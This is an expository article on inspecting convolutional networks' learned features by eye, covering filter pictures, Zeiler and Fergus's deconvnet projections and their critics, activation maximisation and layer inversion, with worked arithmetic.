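# Inspecting the learned features of convolutional networks by eye, and what this cannot show

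## What can be looked at in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program that classifies images through a stack of layers, which measure small patterns in an image and then patterns among those patterns. Programmers don't specify the patterns. The network starts from random numbers, and a training procedure adjusts them over many labelled images until most of the answers are right. This produces thousands of pattern detectors with no description of what they detect. To find out, researchers began by looking at drawings of the detectors or of the images that activate them. Researchers dispute how much this can show. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, acknowledged that inspection by eye had given interesting results, but argued that understanding a network also requires knowing how common each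 kind of detector is and which ones are meaningless.

Researchers used convolutional networks to recognize handwritten characters as early as the 1990s. The networks spread through computer vision after one won a 2012 contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Image Classification with CNNs*, a lecture from a Stanford course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) say these networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Since 2021, another design, the transformer, has largely replaced them.

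### From filter to activation map

A computer stores a grey photograph as one grid of numbers and a colour photograph as three, one each for red, green and blue. These grids are the image's channels. A convolutional network can scan a grey image with a three-by-three block of weights in which every row is 1, 0, −1. The network places the block over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. It then moves the block along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. Over a patch whose rows are all 9, 9, 1 (light on the left, dark on the right), the sum is 3 × (9 − 1) = 24. The sum is 0 over an evenly lit patch and −24 over the mirror image of the first patch. The sums form a new grid, the activation map, whose large positive values mark places where the image changes from light to dark, going left to right. Since the weights stay the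 same at every position, a pattern produces the same sum anywhere in the image.

When the input has several channels, the block has a slice of weights for each one, and the network adds the slices' results together at each position (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). Li and colleagues work through an example with a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and a block of 5 × 5 × 3 weights. Each value in the activation map is a sum of 75 products plus a constant, and the map measures 28 × 28 because the block fits into 28 positions across and 28 down. Six such blocks produce six maps. Together these form a six-channel "image", the input to the next layer, whose blocks must therefore be six slices deep.

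Between layers, most networks replace every negative value with zero, so the −24 above would become 0. Many also shrink the maps by pooling, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square.

When layers are stacked, each value in a later layer depends on a larger area of the photograph. With 3 × 3 layers, a value in the second layer depends on 5 × 5 pixels and a value in the third on 7 × 7 (Simonyan and Zisserman, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). Pooling widens the area faster. Later layers can therefore respond to larger patterns. Google Research's post *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in the network GoogLeNet from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

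### Counting the parts

A filter is the whole block of weights that produces one activation map. It has one slice for each input channel, called a spatial filter, so a layer with *c* input channels and *d* output channels has *d* filters and *c* × *d* spatial filters. A unit is one output channel treated as a single detector. Some authors call this a "neuron", while others use "neuron" only for the channel's value at one position, as the full-length *Feature Visualization* article does (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017). A unit's feature is the pattern it responds to.

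The difference between filters and spatial filters matters a good deal once one starts counting. VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman built at Oxford, has thirteen convolutional layers, all with 3 × 3 filters. Its channel widths give these totals:

| Layer | Input channels | Units | Spatial filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 192 |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 16,384 |
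| 5 | 128 | 256 | 32,768 |
| 6 and 7 | 256 | 256 | 65,536 each |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 9 to 13 | 512 | 512 | 262,144 each |

The whole network has 4,224 units and 1,634,496 spatial filters. A patient person could look at every unit, but looking at every spatial filter for one second each would take about nineteen days without a break.

### Weights, found images, computed images

A person who wants to judge by eye what a unit detects has three kinds of thing to look at.

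A layer's weights are the most direct thing to look at. They fully specify what the layer computes, and they don't depend on the choice of test images.

To find a unit's top-activating images, the researcher runs a dataset of images through the network, records how strongly the unit responds to each, and keeps the few images or patches with the strongest response. These are real photographs and easy to recognise, but each contains many things, and the viewer has to guess which of them activated the unit.

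Computed images come from a procedure called activation maximisation. It starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether making it lighter or darker would raise the unit's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. In the notation of *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of such methods, the target is

x* = arg max *a*(θ, x), taken over all images x,

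where *a* is the activation of the chosen unit and θ stands for the network's trained weights, which stay fixed throughout. Given a good built-in model of what natural images look like, the procedure doesn't need the training photographs, which may not be available, and it gives the researcher more control over the contents of the picture.

Both kinds of image show what activates the unit most strongly. Unlike the weights, they do not show what the unit does at the moderate levels of activation that ordinary photographs may produce.

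### Why only the first layer makes a colour picture

A first-layer filter has one slice each for red, green and blue, so one can rescale its weights to the range of a screen and display it as a small colour picture. This picture shows the pattern the filter responds to most strongly, because among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one proportional to the filter gives the largest response. The slides of Li and colleagues show 64 first-layer filters from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. At 11 × 11 pixels each, they are large enough to read, and first-layer filters of this sort often show edges at various angles and pairs of opposing colours. VGG16's first-layer filters are only 3 × 3 pixels, so they show less detail.

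A filter in the second layer of VGG16 has 64 slices, and from the ninth layer on it has 512, too many to display as the colour channels of one image. A more serious problem is that the channels no longer stand for colours. Quinton and Chin's course slides *CPEN400D Part12 convolutional neural networks* describe each channel beyond the first layer as the activation map of a lower-level feature. In the first layer, a slice with rows of 1, 0, −1 would detect an edge in one colour. In a later layer, the same slice applied to input channel 17 responds where that channel's feature is stronger on the left than on the right, which tells viewers very little if they don't know what the feature is.

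In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) draw the slice of weights that connects one input channel to one output channel, and put a computed image for each of the two units beside it. They also use matrix factorisation to reduce the many input channels to three, which they show as colours. This shows whether the weights have a tidy spatial arrangement but, by their own account, not much about what the weights do in the larger network. Because there are so many connections, they generally look at the largest weights and leave out the long tail of small ones, and they say they do not know how much the small ones matter. Inspecting weights therefore involves choosing which ones to look at, even though all of them are visible in principle.

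### A filter as a point with nine coordinates

One can also treat filters as data instead of looking at them one at a time. A 3 × 3 spatial filter consists of nine numbers, which, read in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in nine-dimensional space. Two filters with nearly the same pattern are nearby points. The filters in a layer then form a cloud of points, and one can examine where it is dense, where it is sparse, and what shape it has.

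Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson mean-centre and normalise each point before they measure anything. For example, a spatial filter whose three rows are all 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 has a mean weight of 0.3, and subtracting the mean leaves rows of 0.2, 0, −0.2. The squares of these nine numbers add up to 6 × 0.04 = 0.24, so the length of the vector is √0.24, or about 0.49. Dividing by the length gives rows of 0.41, 0, −0.41, which is a scaled-down version of the edge detector from the beginning.

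A much weaker filter, with rows of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, ends up at the same point. Its mean is 0.01, so the centred rows are 0.01, 0 and −0.01. The length is about 0.024, and dividing by it again gives rows of 0.41, 0 and −0.41. The procedure is designed to let one compare patterns regardless of strength. However, centring discards the filter's response to plain brightness, and normalising discards its size, so a filter with almost no effect on the network counts for as much as a strong one. A filter with nine equal weights has length zero after centring and cannot be placed in the cloud.

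Distances between the processed points are easy to interpret. The edge detector and its mirror image lie 2 apart, the maximum for two points of length 1. The edge detector and the same pattern turned by ninety degrees lie about 1.41 apart. The density at a filter depends on how many other filters lie close to it, so high density means that the filter's kind of pattern is common.

Points with nine coordinates can't be plotted directly, but principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce them to two. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping only the first two directions gives each filter two coordinates to plot, but discards the variation along the others. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson use these two coordinates to sort filters into overlapping groups, from which they build their summaries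 of a layer's shape.

### The claim of 2018

In the introduction to their paper, they write that work on understanding convolutional networks had so far involved "direct human inspection of features constructed in the network" and had produced "very interesting qualitative results". They cite five papers: Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2015), and two 2016 papers by Anh Nguyen and colleagues, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* and *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. Zeiler and Fergus worked mainly with image patches that excite a unit, while the other four papers compute images.

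Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson argue that the study of how networks function is "a problem in data analysis", because "the density of particular features is clearly relevant" and the data contain "anomalous and spurious elements". They conclude that one should model the most frequent patterns in a simple way, but they do not say that any of the five is wrong. They use the word "clearly" for both reasons and give no example of either at that point in the paper.

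In a companion paper, *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning*, Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson (2018) add to the argument by pointing to the very large number of nodes in a network, which the table above shows, and the randomness of training. Simonyan and Zisserman, for example, drew the starting weights of their first network from a normal distribution, and cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images at random. A second run with other random draws would have ended with other filters, so somebody who studies a single network by eye can't tell which of its oddities would come back. Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson conclude that the data will contain outliers "which are not meaningful", and that a useful analysis must find the dense phenomena while allowing one to ignore the sparse ones. They add that in their own method, a handful of outliers can make the topological model useless if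 there is no density threshold. A person looking through pictures can skip an odd one, but has no way of knowing whether a striking one is typical.

A rare filter may still be meaningful, since a layer might well need only one or two detectors for some pattern, and a density threshold would discard them along with the noise. The two approaches also deal with different objects. The five cited works are mostly about what excites a unit, or what a whole layer retains of an image. The 2018 analysis is about spatial filters, and each unit in the later layers of VGG16 has 512 of them. Finding that a certain 3 × 3 pattern is common among 262,144 slices shows something about the layer's weights, but it does not show how many units detect fur.

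Researchers use the word "spurious" for two unrelated faults. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson apply it to a filter that carries no meaningful pattern, whether an outlier, a block of near-zero weights, or noise left over from the random start. We call this a spurious filter. Other researchers apply the word to a well-formed feature that tracks the wrong thing, as when a network recognises boats by the water around them, which is a spurious cue. A density count may help with spurious filters, if they really are sparse. It does not help with the water detector, which may lie in the densest part of the cloud. Only someone who knows that water is not part of a boat would think to question that detector.

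## Zeiler and Fergus: the image patches that excite a unit

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted in 2017), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton printed the 96 first-layer filters of their network, AlexNet. Each filter is 11 × 11 pixels in three colours. (The 64 filters in the Stanford slides come from a smaller, later version.) A viewer can sort most of the 96 into two kinds within a minute. Some are striped patches at various angles and widths, nearly all in black and white, and others are soft blobs or bands of colour.

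The two kinds also sit in different halves of the network. The builders had divided AlexNet between two graphics cards, and the halves exchanged no information in the first two layers. During training, one half developed the black-and-white stripes and the other developed the coloured, blurrier patterns, though nobody had designed the network to separate them.

This oddity comes back after retraining, although Carlsson and Brüel Gabrielsson warned that a network's oddities may not. Voss and colleagues report in *Branch Specialization* (2021) that it reappears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures that start with two separate branches, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They also studied InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers are not split into branches. They analysed the sizes of the weights between these layers to find what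 best predicts which first-layer filters connect to which second-layer ones. The main factor was again colour versus black and white.

Hiroshi Tamura measured what viewers had judged by eye. In *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams*, he found that one half of a two-stream AlexNet responded most strongly to particular orientations and finer detail, while the other responded most strongly to particular colours and coarser detail. In *Acquisition of similar properties by filters in the same stream*, Tamura (2025) then trained sixteen networks whose first layer had 32 streams of two filters each, and scored every filter from 0 to 1 for orientation and for colour. Two filters that responded most strongly to vertical stripes scored 0.84 and 0.85 for orientation but 0.003 for colour. Two magenta filters scored 0.99 for colour and at most 0.22 for orientation. In all sixteen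 networks, the difference between two filters' scores varied with the distance between their streams. The pattern that viewers saw in the 96 pictures of the 2012 gallery was therefore real and repeatable.

### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

Filters beyond the first layer are not readable as pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014), Zeiler and Fergus therefore looked at the patches of real photographs that excite a unit. To find out what in a patch the unit responded to, they sent the activation backwards through the network using a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. The deconvnet needs no further training because it reuses the network's existing filters.

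Zeiler and Fergus put a photograph through the network, choose one activation, and set all the others in that layer to zero. They then unpool, rectify and filter the signal to carry it down to the layer beneath, and repeat these steps until it reaches the pixels.

The first step is unpooling. When a network keeps only the largest value in a square, the other values can't be recovered, but the position of the largest can be recorded. If a 2 × 2 square holds 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row, the network passes on the 7, and the deconvnet records "top right". When a value of 5 later comes back down to this square, the deconvnet puts it in the top right and sets the other three positions to zero. Zeiler and Fergus call these records "switches".

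Rectification then replaces every negative value with zero. Activations are never negative in the forward pass, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't contain negative values either.

The filtering step turns each number back into a patch by multiplying the whole filter by that number. It then adds the patch to the layer beneath, at the place where the number came from. With the edge detector from the previous section, whose rows are 1, 0, −1, a value of 5 produces rows of 5, 0, −5. Where neighbouring patches overlap, their values are added together. In practice, programmers carry out this step by sliding the same filter, flipped vertically and horizontally, over the map.

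The final picture looks like a fragment of the photograph in which some structures stand out more than others. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), noticed that the procedure is almost the same as backpropagation, the standard calculation of how much each pixel affects an activation, and differs only in the rectification step. If a signal of −3 comes down to a position that was active when the photograph went through the network, backpropagation passes on the −3, while the deconvnet changes it to 0. If a signal of +3 comes down to a position that was inactive, backpropagation blocks it and the deconvnet lets it through. A deconvnet picture is therefore not a map of how the pixels affect the unit, though it is easy to mistake for one.

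### Nine patches for each unit

Zeiler and Fergus ran the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set through a trained network. For each unit they displayed, they took the nine strongest activations and printed the projection of each beside the image patch that produced it. Comparing nine patches helps the viewer see which properties can vary without losing the response, which is hard to guess from a single patch. The projections sometimes suggested a common feature that was hard to see in the patches. For one unit in layer 5, the patches appeared to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background.

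The first layer needs no projection. Zeiler and Fergus describe layer 2 units as responding to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3, units respond to textures, such as mesh patterns, and one responds to text. Layer 4 units are more specific to particular classes of object, responding for example to dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 units respond to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in a range of poses.

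They also visualized a random selection of units at eight points during training, this time using only each unit's strongest activation among the training images. Lower layers settled within a few passes through the data, while upper layers took 40 to 50 of the 70 passes. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that one has to train such networks until they fully converge. Some units seemed to change abruptly because a different photograph now produced their strongest activation. If two photographs activate a unit almost equally, a very small change in the unit may give it a completely different picture.

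Two of their experiments tested the pictures without relying on a viewer's impression. In the first, they moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the activity of the layer-5 unit that had responded most strongly. Activity fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the unit's projection, which Zeiler and Fergus took as validation of their other pictures too. In the first of three printed examples, covering a Pomeranian's face reduced the strongest unit's activity and, if the ball in the photograph was still visible, changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheel. In the third photograph, the strongest unit responded to human faces, but the classification depended on a dog. A viewer can therefore correctly identify what the strongest unit detects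 and still be wrong about why the network gave its answer.

In the second experiment, they took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of each face. They then measured how often the resulting change in layer 5 differed in direction between photographs. The disagreement scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes, 0.079 for the nose and 0.107 for randomly placed covers. This is some evidence, though from a small sample of five dogs, that layer 5 represents eyes and noses consistently across dogs. In layer 7 the difference nearly vanished, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random covers.

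### Redesigning the first layer

Zeiler and Fergus put visualization to practical use by inspecting AlexNet. The network's first-layer filters contained very fine patterns and very coarse ones, but few in between. The projections from its second layer contained aliasing, the false pattern that results from sampling a fine pattern too sparsely.

Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. AlexNet's stride was 4. If an image contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, a filter that takes a reading every 4 pixels samples each stripe at a slightly different point. Its readings repeat only after 20 pixels, so the next layer receives the same pattern as it would from stripes four times as wide. Patterns must repeat over more than 8 pixels to avoid this confusion at a stride of 4, but only over more than 4 pixels at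 a stride of 2.

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. Each filter then had 147 weights instead of 363, and the network applied it at about four times as many positions. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing disappeared from the second-layer pictures. On the validation set, the network also had a lower top-1 error (the share of photographs for which its first answer is wrong) and a lower top-5 error (the share for which the right answer is not among its best five).

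| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published in 2012 | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

Zeiler and Fergus had first reproduced AlexNet's published result to within 0.2 points, so the improvement is unlikely to come from comparison with a weak copy. The 1.6-point drop in top-5 error means that about 800 more photographs had the right answer among the network's five guesses. Averaging five of the redesigned networks lowered the error further, to 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for five of the original ones.

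It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from fixing the faults they had seen. They also used a stride of 2 in the second layer, and in layers 3 to 5 they connected maps that AlexNet had kept apart because of its two graphics cards. Their results do not include a network in which only the first layer is different. The second-layer pictures are also slightly ambiguous evidence, since a deconvnet places its copies of the filter at the same spacing as the stride, so the drawing method could have produced some of the artefacts. Even if it did, looking at the filters suggested a specific change, and the network that included it had a lower error.

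The gallery also showed that a few first-layer filters grew to dominate the rest while the new network was training. Zeiler and Fergus therefore capped the root mean square of each filter in the convolutional layers, a measure of the typical size of its weights, at 0.1. They scaled any filter that exceeded this limit back down to it. They call this step "crucial", particularly in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128.

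A viewer can notice a fault of this kind only if all the filters share one brightness scale. Stretching each filter separately to fill the screen's brightness range can make a dominant filter and a nearly dead one look equally strong. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson's normalisation also hides this difference.

The shortage of medium-sized patterns is a fact about the whole set of filters, and no single filter shows it. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson argued in 2018 that facts of this sort call for data analysis. Zeiler and Fergus give no count of fine, medium and coarse filters, only the judgement that there was "little coverage of the mid frequencies". With 96 filters on one page, that rough judgement was good enough to act on, but nobody could make a similar one by looking through all the spatial filters in a late layer of VGG16.

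### What the best nine leave out

For layers 2 to 5, Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random subset of units, which prevented them from showing only the units that make good pictures. But their descriptions single out striking examples, and they don't report how many units in a layer respond to textures, to faces, or to nothing a person could name. A small random sample can also miss common kinds of unit. If a tenth of a layer's units were unreadable, a random sample of sixteen would contain none of them about one time in five (0.9^16 ≈ 0.19).

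The nine patches are a far more selective sample of what a unit does, since they come from at most nine of 50,000 photographs. Suppose a unit responds at strength 10 to dog faces and at strength 8 to round clocks. If the photographs include enough dogs, dog faces fill all nine places and no clocks appear, even though the unit sends the next layer a strong signal for both. The display also leaves out photographs that look like the top nine but leave the unit inactive. A viewer who sees nine dog faces learns that dog faces are sufficient for a strong response, but not that the unit responds to little else.

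The display is also limited because it can only show which of the photographs in the dataset excite a unit most. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 review, calls the deconvnet approach "dataset-centric", in contrast to methods that compute an image from the network alone.

### How far the projection depends on the unit

The projections have a deeper problem than the patches, because a deconvnet picture depends on both the chosen unit and the switches, which come from the photograph. Zeiler and Fergus had already found in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (January 2013) that changing the pooling positions deformed the reconstructed picture. They also found that a network with average pooling, which has no winning positions, gave a picture with no discernible structure. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded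 in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that a deconvnet with switches does not directly show learned features.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tested this by keeping the photograph and its switches fixed while changing the unit. They used the most active unit, then a randomly chosen one, then a random positive mixture of all the units in the layer. If the projection showed what a unit detects, the three pictures should have differed clearly. They barely differed in AlexNet's last pooling layer, and differed even less in its final layer of class scores. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such pictures characterise individual units poorly, especially deep ones.

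Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked whether the projections pick out the main object in a photograph. On 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects, they used each projection as the starting point for a program that separates an object from its background. They scored the results with the standard measure, which divides the area shared by the program's outline and the true outline by the total area the two cover. AlexNet's deconvnet pictures scored 48%, barely more than the 46% for a fixed blob that ignored the photograph, while plain backpropagation scored 57%. This counts against Zeiler and Fergus's suggestion that their projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative. However, Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain the customised network from 2013, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones.

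Why would a picture look so convincing if it depends so little on the unit? Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that the procedure can largely redraw the photograph even when the network has learned nothing. Consider a small patch *y* and a large number of filters *w* with random weights. About half of them respond positively to the patch. If one averages only those, their random differences cancel out, and what remains points in the direction of the patch itself. For normally distributed weights with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average is

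E[*w* | *w*·*y* > 0] = σ √(2/π) · *y*/‖*y*‖.

Max-pooling mostly selects filters with positive responses, because a filter with a negative response has an activation of zero, which is seldom the largest in its pooling square. Rectification removes the negative signals from the layer above, which would otherwise cancel the positive ones. Adding the selected filters at every position then produces something close to the photograph.

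Their experiments support this. In a small random network without max-pooling, a deconvnet turned a photograph of a tabby cat into noise. The cat became recognisable when max-pooling was added, and it was also recognisable in a VGG16 with random weights. Trained filters do remove some parts of the photograph, such as patches without edges, but Nie and colleagues found that the result hardly changes with the choice of class output. They compared pictures for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs and found much smaller differences than with plain backpropagation. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) also lists the deconvnet among the methods whose pictures are independent of the weights in later layers.

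Much of this later evidence concerns class outputs, whereas Zeiler and Fergus visualized units in convolutional layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparison in the last pooling layer comes closest to Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5, and it leaves the projections from layers 2 and 3 largely untested. The choice of patches is also more reliable than the projections, because the nine strongest photographs are selected using the unit's actual activations, which depend on all the trained weights leading up to it. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that such a photograph already represents the unit before any projection. Nine patches of dog faces would therefore still be evidence about a unit without the projections.

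The interpretation of the layer 5 unit as a grass detector is more doubtful, because the unit's patches seemed unrelated and the interpretation depends on the projections. Covering the grass with a grey square and recording the unit's activity would test it directly, but the three occlusion examples that Zeiler and Fergus printed involve faces and lettering.

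## Images computed to excite a unit

The photograph that most strongly activates a unit doesn't show which of its contents the unit responds to. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, where the grass may or may not matter. If an image computed from random noise for the same unit also contains grass, the grass probably matters. Similarly, when Google researchers computed images of dumbbells in 2015, the dumbbells had arms attached, which suggested that the network had learned the two together.

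Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method, activation maximisation. They wanted to see what units beyond the first layer respond to. Collecting the strongest inputs from a dataset left them unsure how many to keep and how to tell what those inputs had in common, so they computed a single input instead:

x* = arg max *a*(θ, x), taken over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ.

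As before, *a* is the unit's activation and θ is the trained weights. The length of the image, ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The length is fixed at ρ because a unit that responds to a pattern usually responds more to the same pattern at higher contrast, so the calculation might otherwise never end. For a first-layer unit, the solution is a picture of its filter, so activation maximisation provides for later layers the kind of picture that viewers already had for the first.

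Erhan and colleagues used networks that were not convolutional and very small images, namely handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 × 12. For units in the third layer, they compared the results from nine random starting images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because such a calculation can end in many different places. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the results no longer agreed. They suspected that the method had worked because the images were so simple, and thought it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a late unit for larger images.

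Erhan and colleagues admit that they might have dismissed one network because its first-layer filters looked like a poor model of natural images. But the images they computed for its second layer showed clear edges and gratings.

### One round of the calculation

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they drop the fixed length and subtract a penalty for large pixel values:

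arg max *S*(I) − λ‖I‖², taken over all images I,

where *S*(I) is the network's score for a chosen class and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In each round, backpropagation computes the rate at which the score would rise if a pixel became lighter. The program subtracts the penalty's rate of change, which is 2λ times the pixel's current value. It then raises the pixel's value slightly if the result is positive and lowers it slightly if the result is negative.

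We can follow the procedure by hand for the edge detector with rows of 1, 0, −1, using λ = 0.5, a step size of 0.5 and a starting patch of zeros. In the first round, the penalty has no effect because the patch is all zeros, so the rates equal the weights. The left column moves to 0.5, the middle one stays at 0 and the right one moves to −0.5. In the second round, the penalty reduces the left column's rate from 1 to 0.5, and the column moves by half of that, to 0.75. It then moves to 0.875 and continues towards 1, while the right column continues towards −1, so the patch approaches a copy of the filter. Without the penalty, the left column would go to 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on without limit.

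In a deep network, the effect of one pixel on the unit's activation depends on the other pixels, so it changes with each round of adjustments to the image. The calculation may therefore end at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve even though a very different image would excite the unit more.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman maximised the raw class score rather than the probability the network derives from it. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second score to −2 raises the first class's probability to 98%, even though its own score hasn't changed. An image could therefore reach a high probability just by looking unlike the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear.

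### Why the bare result looks like noise

A penalty on large pixel values stops them from growing without limit but does little to make the image recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, explain that many of the vast number of possible images excite a unit strongly without resembling anything a person could name. Following the gradient alone produces one of these unrecognisable images, full of very fine detail.

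Some arithmetic suggests why an image computed only to excite a unit looks like static. An input image for AlexNet has 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 values. Suppose that changing any value by one level of brightness changes the unit's activation by 0.01. Changing every value by one level, in whichever direction raises the activation, would then raise it by about 1,546, though a viewer could hardly see the change. Nothing in the objective makes neighbouring pixels change in the same direction, whereas in a photograph they mostly show the same surface and have similar values.

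Researchers therefore add constraints that favour images with some of the properties of photographs. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, combined several, because earlier pictures had been hard to recognise. These are the main ones that people have designed by hand:

| Constraint | What it does | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|---|
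| Size penalty | Pulls pixel values towards zero | Moderate contrast |
| Blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours | Smooth areas, but also soft edges |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Flat patches with clearer borders |
| Jitter | Shifts the image slightly between steps | Patterns that survive a small shift |
| Centre bias | Gives central pixels more rounds than those at the edge | A single object in the middle |
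| Average photograph as the start | Replaces the random noise | Natural colours and layout |

The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, each raised to a power β. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 10 along a row. If β is 1, a single jump adds 10 to the penalty, and so do ten steps of 1. If β is 2, the jump adds 100, while the ten steps still add only 10. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) found that a β of 1 left isolated spikes in their pictures, while a β of 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. A soft edge in such a picture may therefore come from the exponent rather than the network.

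People usually set the strength of these constraints by looking at the results. In their 2016 work with an image generator, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated a unit, so a clear picture is not evidence of an especially strong response.

### Inverting a whole layer

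Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how much of a photograph survives at each layer. They run a photograph through the network up to a chosen layer, record all of that layer's activations, and set the photograph aside. Starting from random noise, they then change the pixels until the layer's activations match the recorded ones:

x* = arg min ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x), taken over all images x,

where Φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, Φ₀ is the recorded list, and R is the penalty that favours natural-looking images.

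They did this for 100 photographs and every layer of a close copy of AlexNet. To measure the error, they divided the distance between the two lists of activations by the average distance between the lists for two different photographs. With the settings they preferred, the error rarely exceeded 20%. The pictures from the convolutional layers stay faithful to the photograph, although they become fuzzier with depth. The last few layers, in which each unit draws on the whole image, produce pictures made of similar parts. A photograph of a flamingo turns into several flamingos, or pieces of them, at different positions and sizes. Since the network's activations for these pictures are nearly the same as for the original, its late layers must discard much of the information about how many things there are and where they are.

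The experiment also shows how much a recognisable picture depends on its constraint. For the final layer, the average error was 5.3% with the weakest total-variation penalty, 5.9% with one ten times as strong, and 8.5% with one a hundred times as strong. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose the strongest penalty for the late layers, despite its larger error, because they wanted pictures that meant something to a viewer. With a much weaker penalty, the match was very accurate but the picture barely resembled a natural image.

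Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted parts of layers, using only one of AlexNet's two halves at a time. They recovered coarse colour from one half and fine light-and-dark detail from the other, which matches the division viewers had noticed among the 96 first-layer filters. But inverting a layer does not show what any single unit detects, or whether later layers use the information the layer retains.

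Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's activations. It recovered colours and rough contours from late layers, and even from the class probabilities. Such a network can also learn what usually accompanies a given set of activations, so some of the detail in its reconstructions may come from its training data rather than from information in the layer.

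### Several pictures for one unit

A unit that detects grocery stores must respond to both rows of fruit and a shop front seen from the car park. A single computed image can mix the two. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune call such units multifaceted, and compute a separate image for each kind of input.

For a class unit, "Multifaceted Feature Visualization" takes the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and records the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer. PCA reduces each photograph's activations to 50 numbers, and t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a map, reduces those to two. A clustering program divides the map into ten groups. The method then averages the 15 photographs nearest each group's centre and uses the blurred result as the starting image for activation maximisation.

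The ten images for the bell pepper unit include a red pepper on a white background, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. Those for the cinema unit include rows of seats and a façade at night. For units inside the network, which have no class label, Nguyen and colleagues start from the 1,000 photographs or patches, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. This sample is far larger than Zeiler and Fergus's nine, so one kind of image is less likely to dominate. In the examples they chose to print, units in the first two layers show no clearly different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differ increasingly, first in small changes of pose and colour and later in the scenes they show.

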